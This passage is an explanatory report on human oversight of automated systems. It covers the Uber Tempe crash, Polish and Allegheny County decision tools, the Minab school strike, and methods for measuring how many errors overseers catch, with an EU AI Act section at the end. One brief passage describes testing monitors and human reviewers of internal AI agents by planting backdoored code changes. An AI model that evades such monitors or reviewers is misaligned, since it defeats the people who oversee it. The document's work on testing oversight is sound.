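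An overseer who can correct single outputs may not have the authority to stop the whole system. A radiologist may be free to correct a tool's reading of any scan but have no way to get a faulty tool switched off. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

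Overseers also have to know how to use the means they have. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic stabiliser system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency, partly because they had too little information and training. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

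| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and the pedestrian was in an attentive driver's normal field of view |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency, but held back braking for one second and gave no alert |
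| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone had distracted her. She was streaming a television show, and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she kept her phone.

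The driver had the authority and the means to prevent the crash. Braking in an emergency was her job, the brakes worked, and touching the pedal would have disengaged the automated system immediately. The car needed about two seconds to stop, so an attentive driver coming out of the curve would have had 1.9 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking.

But Uber had made the car depend almost entirely on the operator's attention. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled during testing because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. When Uber's system recognised an emergency, it held back braking for a second because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. That second was partly meant to let the operator take over, but the system didn't alert her as soon as it recognised the emergency, and when the alert came, it was too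 late for anyone to react.

Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, full braking as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have removed most of the car's speed. So the system still had time to reduce the harm when a person no longer did.

About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator could have spotted the danger or told the driver to put her phone away. The car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

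Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it had also lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25. If an operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to their supervisor.

### Why Polish clerks rarely changed a profile

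Counsellors in Poland's job centres had the authority and means to overrule the software they worked with, but also good reasons not to. In 2014, the government introduced software that used 24 questions to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software put about a third of them in the third profile, and job centres offered these people very little. Unemployed people could not appeal against their profile, but the counsellor handling their case could change it.

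Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. The option worked, since 49.3% of counsellors had used it at least once. But they had to write a justification for every change, and the ministry could inspect it. The software also warned them that it recorded all changes.

In Poland in 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

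Accepting the software's result required no justification, even if the result was wrong. This raises the amount of evidence an overseer needs before objecting. Suppose a missed error does harm M, a needless override does harm N, and every override also costs the overseer k in paperwork and worry. An overseer who gives all three the same weight will override only when the probability q that the system is wrong is high enough:

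q > (N + k) / (M + N)

For example, if M is 4, N is 1 and k is 0, meaning that overriding has no downside for the overseer, the threshold is 20%. If k is 2, the threshold rises to 60%. An overseer who cared only about their own interests, and whom nobody would blame for accepting a wrong result, would never override.

The low rate of changes doesn't show how many profiles were wrong or whether counsellors agreed with the software. In an official evaluation, 80% of local job centres concluded that the system should change. Counsellors could also influence a profile by choosing which standard answers to record, which the override statistics didn't count. For instance, the list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so a counsellor might record "too much competition" instead.

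*How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it. Research limited to the psychology of overreliance would miss most of these influences. The government decided to abolish the system after criticism from campaigners and auditors and a 2018 ruling by the Constitutional Court.

### Why staff in Allegheny County did better

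Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, departed from a risk score much more often, especially when the score was wrong. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which cases the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced software that gave most cases a score from 1 to 20. It labelled a case "mandatory" if the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was among the highest, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

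A technical fault then caused the software to use wrong data in some cases, such as a zero when a family had a relevant history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with scores recalculated from the correct data. Most differences were small, but some were large enough to put a case in the wrong category.

| Cases | Share that staff chose to investigate |
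|---|---|
| All those labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Those labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Staff were twice as likely to investigate a case with a score of 11–15 if the fault had made the score too low. Their extra concern seems to have been justified, since social workers who followed up these cases offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15% in other investigated cases with scores in the same range. Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

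De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success, based on their analysis and discussions with county staff. Staff still had the information from the call and could open the county's records, which contained the correct family history even when the software used the wrong one. They had time to review this information. They also knew how to interpret the records because they had learned to make these decisions before the software existed.

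The study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these mattered most. Staff who joined after the software was introduced might not do as well. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a decision that matched it wasn't necessarily right.

Allegheny County's staff didn't investigate about a third of the "mandatory" cases, even though each exception needed a supervisor's approval. This share can't be compared directly with Poland's 0.58%, because Allegheny's staff made the decision themselves with the score as one input, while Polish counsellors had to reverse a result. The county also investigated only about 45% of cases overall. But the type of hurdle may have mattered too, because a supervisor who approves a decision in advance shares responsibility for it, while a clerk who only files a written justification must defend it alone.

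### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. Sources told Egypt Independent that the US military had outdated intelligence and believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base.

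Senior officials said the Pentagon was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency". The sources said this directly contributed to the deadly strike on the Minab school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes other press reports, citing US officials, that also blame over-reliance on AI.

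Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In March, some officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected a common human mistake in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

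The last of these accounts seems to conflict with CNN's, since repeated warnings would have given reviewers a reason to doubt the target. Both could be true if the people who saw the warnings weren't the people who approved the strike. In that case, the final reviewers might have had full power to stop it without knowing they needed to. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't show what the person knew or how long they had to decide.

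The people checking targets may have had very little time. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single team checking them one by one would have had less than 90 seconds for each, although in practice many people would have shared the work.

If CNN's sources are right, the platform let people ignore a warning. The designers could have prevented it from passing on a target until someone had rechecked the intelligence. That would have made the check harder to skip, but people in a hurry might still have recorded a check they hadn't made.

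Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November. An official told Egypt Independent that the military needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Without the findings, outsiders can't establish who saw the warnings, whether those people could have delayed the strike, or how much Maven influenced the decision.

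### Who gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term compares the nearest human operator, who protects the system by absorbing blame, to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms do. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. A democratic review would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

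The Tempe crash fits Elish's description only in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. So the law punished the person closest to the crash, even though the NTSB found that the company's poor risk assessment and supervision had contributed to it. But the operator had more control than the people Elish has in mind, because she could have braked if she had been watching the road.

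Defenders of naming a responsible person reply that people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people using an automated aid made fewer errors of automation bias if the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Uber's experience is also consistent with this, since operators whose supervisors rarely looked at the videos had less reason to put their phones away.

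In Poland, accountability had the opposite effect. Counsellors had to answer for the profiles they changed but not for the ones they accepted, so accepting was the safer choice. A job centre could reduce this imbalance by asking counsellors to justify a random sample of accepted profiles as well. It would also have to give them time to examine the profiles, because accountability alone doesn't make a careful check possible.

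So the two arguments are compatible. Naming an overseer is a useful safeguard if that person can examine the system's output and act on what they find. Otherwise, it may frighten them or protect their employer, but it won't prevent many errors.

### Stop-work authority

Many workplaces give ordinary workers stop-work authority, the right to halt work that looks unsafe. Its history suggests that people who have such a right often don't use it.

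Airline pilots are a good test of whether people with the authority and means to stop something will do so, because they are highly trained and have full control of the aircraft. If a plane is too fast, too high or otherwise outside the airline's limits as it nears the runway, the pilots are supposed to abandon the landing and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that they do so in only about 3% of these cases.

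Some of the other 97% were reasonable decisions, because most of these landings end safely and flying round again uses fuel, causes delays and carries its own risks. But each safe landing may teach pilots that they can ignore the limits. Alert fatigue can develop in much the same way.

Senior people's behavior can strongly affect whether their juniors speak up. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a senior surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up. The surgeon then deliberately made a mistake in a simulated operation. In the encouraged group, 82% of students spoke up, compared with 30% in the discouraged group. Both groups were equally free to object, so the surgeon's manner probably caused the difference. Experienced staff may be less easily influenced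 than students, and questioning a surgeon is a smaller step than halting an operation.

Staff also have to be told that they won't be punished for stopping. In February 2018, Uber sent supervisors a memo reminding them that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. The NTSB found that this memo was the company's only communication with operators about fatigue. Fatigue didn't cause the Tempe crash, but operators are unlikely to rely on a protection that the company describes mainly to supervisors.

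Another way to encourage people to intervene is to make the first step small. In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The production line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. A worker who is unsure can therefore ask for help without deciding alone whether to stop the line. An AI system could similarly let an overseer hold a single decision while a colleague looks at it. This works only if the decision can wait and the colleague answers quickly.

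Managers can go too far in encouraging people to stop a system. If nobody reviews the stops, some overseers may halt the system so often that it becomes useless, or override it for bad reasons, as a racist admissions officer does in Sterz and colleagues' example. Managers can review stops to learn from them without punishing honest mistakes. They could also compare how often different overseers intervene, as long as they don't treat a low number as a sign of good work.

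Stopping a system can be dangerous. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, and a patient may need some of the sedative from the nurse's pump. Designers therefore have to decide what the system does after someone stops it. The pump could switch to a low dose that a doctor has approved in advance, which would make it safer for the nurse to press the button before she is certain that something is wrong.

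## Measuring how many errors an overseer catches

Organisations often judge overseers by their override rate, the share of the system's outputs that they reject. A low rate can mean that the system is usually right or that the overseer isn't paying attention. Suppose two radiologists check the same 1,000 readings from a tool that detects haemorrhages, and 50 of the readings are wrong. If each radiologist overrides 60 readings, both have an override rate of 6%, but one could have caught most of the errors and the other only a few.

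| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Agreement with the tool | 94% | 94% |
| Errors caught, of 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Correct readings overridden, of 950 | 20 | 55 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 2.1% | 5.8% |

A person who overrode 60 readings at random would catch three errors on average, so B does little better than chance. A manager who knew only the override and agreement rates couldn't tell A from B. To fill in the other rows, someone has to know which readings were wrong.

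If the organisation knows how often the system is wrong, the override rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate:

highest possible catch rate = override rate / error rate

An overseer who rejects 1% of outputs when 5% are wrong has caught at most a fifth of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes ways to audit AI used in software security, concludes that a person who never overrides a machine that makes errors isn't reviewing it. Drawing that conclusion requires a long enough record, because 50 outputs from a system with a 1% error rate will contain no errors about 60% of the time. A high override rate is even less informative, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections.

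### Planting known errors

A planted-error test inserts known errors into the work an overseer reviews and counts how many the overseer catches. Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment was one example. To test its radiologists, a hospital could start by collecting old scans on which later tests confirmed a bleed, and pair each one with a false "no bleed" reading from the AI tool.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing how people and AI judge scientific answers, recommends starting with a verified answer and introducing a single error. If a hospital tested a radiologist with a case that contained several errors, it couldn't be sure which one the radiologist had noticed.

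The hospital also needs old scans with correct readings, so that it can count needless overrides. Without them, every old scan in the worklist would have an incorrect reading, and radiologists could pass the test by learning to recognise old scans.

Software then mixes the test cases into the ordinary worklist. Radiologists can know that the hospital runs such tests, as long as they can't tell which cases are tests. For each case, the software records whether the radiologist overrode the tool, what she said was wrong, and how long she took. Her reason matters because she might reject the tool's reading over a harmless scanner artefact without seeing the bleed.

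The test must not hurt anyone. If the old scans carry invented names, the software must stop the resulting reports from reaching a ward. If the hospital plants an error in a current patient's case, it must restore the correct reading before anyone acts on the error. Once the radiologist has responded, the software shows her whether the case was a test and whether she got it right. The hospital can then calculate the catch rate from the planted errors and the false alarm rate from the verified correct readings.

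A low catch rate can have different causes, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests also measuring how many planted faults people catch without the machine's help. If radiologists find 85% of the bleeds on unmarked scans but only 60% when the tool labels the scans clear, the tool is probably misleading them. If they find 60% either way, they may need better training or more time.

### Choosing errors that resemble real ones

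The share of errors an overseer catches depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed code for hardware designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other language models had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 artificial bugs in the same designs. The artificial bugs were simple changes, such as a swapped operator. The real bugs may be harder to spot because they sit in code that a language model wrote to look right. Most of the recent evidence comes from tests of AI reviewers, so the size of the effect may differ for people.

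*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that almost every system caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. A tester can therefore produce almost any catch rate by changing the mix of subtle and blatant errors, and should report a separate rate for each.

Testers also tend to plant visible errors, although some errors are omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted.

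The safest source of errors for testing an overseer is probably a record of errors the system has made. *BuggyMLE* (2026) provides a five-point scale for screening invented errors, which runs from overt sabotage to subtle mistakes that an honest engineer might make. Even a record of real errors can't include a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

Some regulators already require tests like these. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out that US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. They propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of their internal AI agents and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Outside testers have already planted failures to test the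 monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

### Threat Image Projection

Airports have run planted-error tests for more than 20 years. Threat Image Projection (TIP) adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture; otherwise, staff search the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes another message that appears when a screener misses a fake.

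*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published analysis. It covers 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags.

Buser and colleagues first measured how reliably the scores separate good screeners from weak ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the screener.

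| Reliability | Fake threats needed per screener, first half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few fakes to reach 0.8, and nobody saw enough to reach 0.9. The number of fakes needed rose because average scores rose, which left smaller differences between screeners for the test to detect. Scores may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they got to know the pictures. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations, and recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average score approaches 90%.

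They then compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items and a higher share of the fakes. But screeners who were better at finding fakes were also better at finding real items. A score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of finding a real item by nearly half, roughly the difference between finding 79% and 85%. TIP can therefore show which screeners are better and whether performance is changing, but its catch rate is too high to use as an estimate for real threats.

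Threat image projection (TIP) software tests baggage screeners by adding fake threats to X-ray images, but the scores can mislead if the images look unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that 51 screeners judged 34% of 600 TIP images to contain a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of the images in which the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8% of those in which it had added the threat to a bag. Screeners could learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons, which would raise their scores and make passengers less safe.

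The airport's data also lack a usable false alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the machines reported only the total number of rejections. In a separate paper, Hofer and Schwaninger advise airports to use sensitivity measures such as d' instead of the catch rate alone. Airports could do this by showing complete stored images of bags, some with a threat and some without.

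### How many errors a test needs

The number of errors needed to estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62.

| Margin | Errors needed | Outputs needed if 1 in 1,000 is naturally wrong | Outputs needed if 1 in 50 contains a planted error |
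|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 62,000 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 246 | 246,000 | 12,300 |
| 3 points | 683 | 683,000 | 34,150 |

A reviewer who handles 210 cases per shift would need 295 shifts, more than a year's work, to see 62 natural errors. Someone else would also have to work out the right answer in all 62,000 cases to know which 62 were wrong. With planted errors, the same reviewer would need 15 shifts, and the tester would already know the answers.

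The tester needs a separate sample to measure the false alarm rate. Estimating a rate near 5% to within two points takes about 456 outputs that someone has verified as correct.

Comparing overseers takes many more planted errors than measuring one overseer. If one catches 80% of errors and another catches 70%, a tester would need to plant about 290 errors for each of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If an organisation ranks its overseers after testing each on 20 errors, the ranking will mostly reflect chance.

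A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence. If someone passes k trials without a failure, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/k. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) applies this rule to its own check of 40 judgements. The check found no disagreements, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%. The approximation is poor for very small tests. The exact calculation shows that a reviewer who catches five errors out of five could have a true catch rate as low as 55%.

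These formulas assume that trials are independent. If 31 reviewers each see the same two planted errors, the tester has 62 responses to only two errors.

### Does planting errors inflate the catch rate?

Planting errors makes them more common, so the prevalence effect can raise the catch rate during the test. In the table above, planting raises the error rate from 0.1% to 2.1%, which is 21 times the usual rate. Reviewers may also be more careful if they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge.

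The objection is strongest against a test that lasts a week. If an organisation plants errors all year, reviewers always work at the higher error rate, and they should catch real errors at about the same rate as planted ones, provided they can't tell the two apart. Airports use TIP partly to keep screeners expecting threats. The measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues.

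For a short test, signal detection theory offers a rough correction. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors and overrides 10% of correct outputs during the test, which gives a d' of 2.12. In ordinary work, she overrides only 2% of outputs. Since nearly all outputs are correct, her ordinary false alarm rate is also about 2%. If her d' hasn't changed, her ordinary catch rate is the value of H for which

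z(H) = d' + z(F) = 2.12 − 2.05 = 0.07

This gives a catch rate of about 53% instead of 80%. Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes that she searches just as thoroughly when errors are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rarer.

The tester could also plant errors at different rates, for example in 4% of the outputs one group reviews and 1% of the outputs another group reviews. If the group given more errors catches a clearly larger share of them, the catch rate for natural errors is probably lower than either group's rate.

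A third check uses natural errors that someone finds later. Suppose reviewers caught 85% of planted errors but 4 of 10 natural ones. Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate, but reviewers with a true catch rate of 85% would catch four or fewer out of ten less than once in 500 times. The planted errors must be easier to catch, or the reviewers must be behaving differently during the test.

### Blind second review

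In a blind second review, another expert judges a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the overseer's decision. This measures performance on errors the AI actually made, so the errors are realistic. If the second expert's judgments reveal 40 AI errors and the overseer caught 24 of them, the overseer's estimated catch rate is 60%. This estimate will be too high if both experts tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when some errors are much harder to see than others.

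Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors by medical AI systems. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. When agreement is this low, a second reviewer who disagrees with the overseer hasn't necessarily found a mistake. Several reviewers could judge each disputed case, but this quickly becomes expensive.

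Blinding can fail by accident. In one check for *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), the name of each case ended in a code that revealed the right answer. The annotator reported not noticing the codes, and the researchers removed them from later studies.

### Outcomes with and without the overseer

The most direct test of effective oversight is to send a randomly chosen set of outputs to an overseer, let the rest bypass review, and compare the harm from each set. The comparison covers the whole process from detection to final correction, including the damage from needless overrides. If bypassing review could hurt someone, auditors can examine both sets of outputs before anyone uses them.

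*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a similar comparison of work done with and without AI, in which the auditor doesn't know which is which. The same method can be used to calculate how much review time it takes to prevent one error. If 5% of outputs are wrong without a reviewer and 2% with one, and each review takes six minutes, preventing one error takes 6 / 0.03 = 200 minutes. Review is worthwhile if an error takes longer than that to fix.

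If review cut the error rate from 5% to 2%, a study would need about 585 outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If review cut the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would need about 47,000 in each group.

Using records of ordinary work takes less effort than running a separate test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects found later, and whether and how a person reviewed each output. But companies tend to send their riskiest outputs for review, so reviewed outputs could have more defects than unreviewed ones even if the reviewers are good.

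### Logs and eye tracking

Logs of review time and opened files can only prove that a review didn't happen, as in the case of Cigna's 1.2-second denials. Speed and confidence are also poor measures of how many errors an overseer catches. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully.

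More detailed logs can show how much work people hand to an AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recorded the keystrokes and screens of 40 programmers who had either one hour or four hours for a task. They estimated that AI saved 45% of the steps programmers would have needed without it when the deadline was one hour, and 31% when it was four hours.

The researchers report that simpler measures did not detect this difference. But people kept 15% of the AI-written code with the short deadline and 5% with the long one. That gap is larger in relative terms, though it narrowly missed statistical significance with so few people. None of these measures shows whether the programmers caught the AI's mistakes.

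Eye tracking can distinguish a radiologist who never looked at a bleed from one who looked at it and mistook it for an artefact. The first might need a better search routine, and the second might need more training in reading scans. The equipment is easier to use in a laboratory than at work. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider body-worn and eye-tracking sensors too invasive and fragile for a submarine's crew. They propose estimating the crew's workload from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels, but they haven't tested whether these estimates predict how well people review alerts.

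### Randomising the AI's advice

A tester can measure deference by randomly varying the AI's recommendation, as the coin-flip trial did with analysts. If 70% of people choose an option when the AI favours it and 40% choose it when the AI favours the alternative, the advice has shifted their choices by 30 percentage points. The shift doesn't show whether people are deferring too much, because a large shift is reasonable if the AI knows more than they do. If one option is harmful, the tester has to make sure nobody acts on it.

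### How people could game each measure

Staff have a reason to game a measure when their jobs depend on it, and so do employers when they must show that their oversight works.

| Measure | How staff could game it | How employers could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Learn to recognise the fakes, or warn colleagues | Plant obvious errors, or reuse old ones |
| Blind second review | Tell the second reviewer what they decided | Choose lenient reviewers or easy cases |
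| Outcome comparison | Take more care than usual during the trial | Stop looking for harm too early |
| Review logs | Leave files open and click through every page | Set a minimum time and call it proof of checking |
| Eye tracking | Look at the required areas without thinking | Test people only when they are rested and unhurried |
| Randomised advice | Reject some advice to look independent | Ask only about matters on which staff have firm views |

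Results can also be misleading without anyone cheating. In 2015, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that its local staff had run at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Aviation Security* (2016). TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Staff at 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

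Missing data can also hide poor results. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results in 2013, which the TSA attributed mainly to its equipment. An employer could conceal a low catch rate by leaving broken recording software unrepaired.

An outside tester who chooses the errors, keeps them secret and receives the results directly would prevent many of these problems. This costs money, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that such studies need people trained in experimental methods. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests after the AI or the staff change. A small test after each major update could be a reasonable compromise. A test with twenty planted errors is too small to measure a slight decline in the catch rate, but it would nearly always reveal a fall from 80% to 40%.

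## What the law requires and what an auditor can check

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it sets no minimum catch rate or requirement to plant errors. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the haemorrhage tool, the provider is the manufacturer and the deployer is the hospital.

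### What providers and deployers must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias)
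- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because it covers only whether overseers are aware of the bias, not whether they can resist it. A provider might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual. Warnings reduced automation bias in Vicente and Matute's experiments but did not eliminate it, so an overseer can know about the bias and still accept a wrong answer.

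*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes responsibility for reducing automation bias as unevenly divided between providers and deployers. Article 14, which applies to providers, names automation bias, but the deployer's duties in Article 26 don't mention it. Yet the deployer sets the quotas and shifts, which also affect how closely people check the system's output.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the check disproportionate.) If each person accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, they will both accept only 9% of them. If the same lookalikes fool both people,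 the figure stays at 30%.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This duty falls on the organisation. Article 26 doesn't give the individual overseer a right to halt the system, or protection from a manager who objects to the halt.

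Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to measure how often a reviewer catches rare errors. If 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 210 cases per shift, five shifts a week, would see about 27 natural errors in six months. From those 27, an auditor could estimate a catch rate near 80% only to within about 15 percentage points. The logs may also show what the system did but not what the overseer did.

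Neither article mentions the time allowed for each case, the number of alerts or the length of a shift. An auditor could argue that "necessary support" covers all three, but a deployer could reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

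| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The postponement did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but other amendments may narrow their scope. The Commission can limit how Article 14 applies to some Annex I products if other EU law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products.

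Outside the public sector, a system that was already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold. A private recruiter could buy a ranking program in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the provider first sold that model before December 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but providers have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

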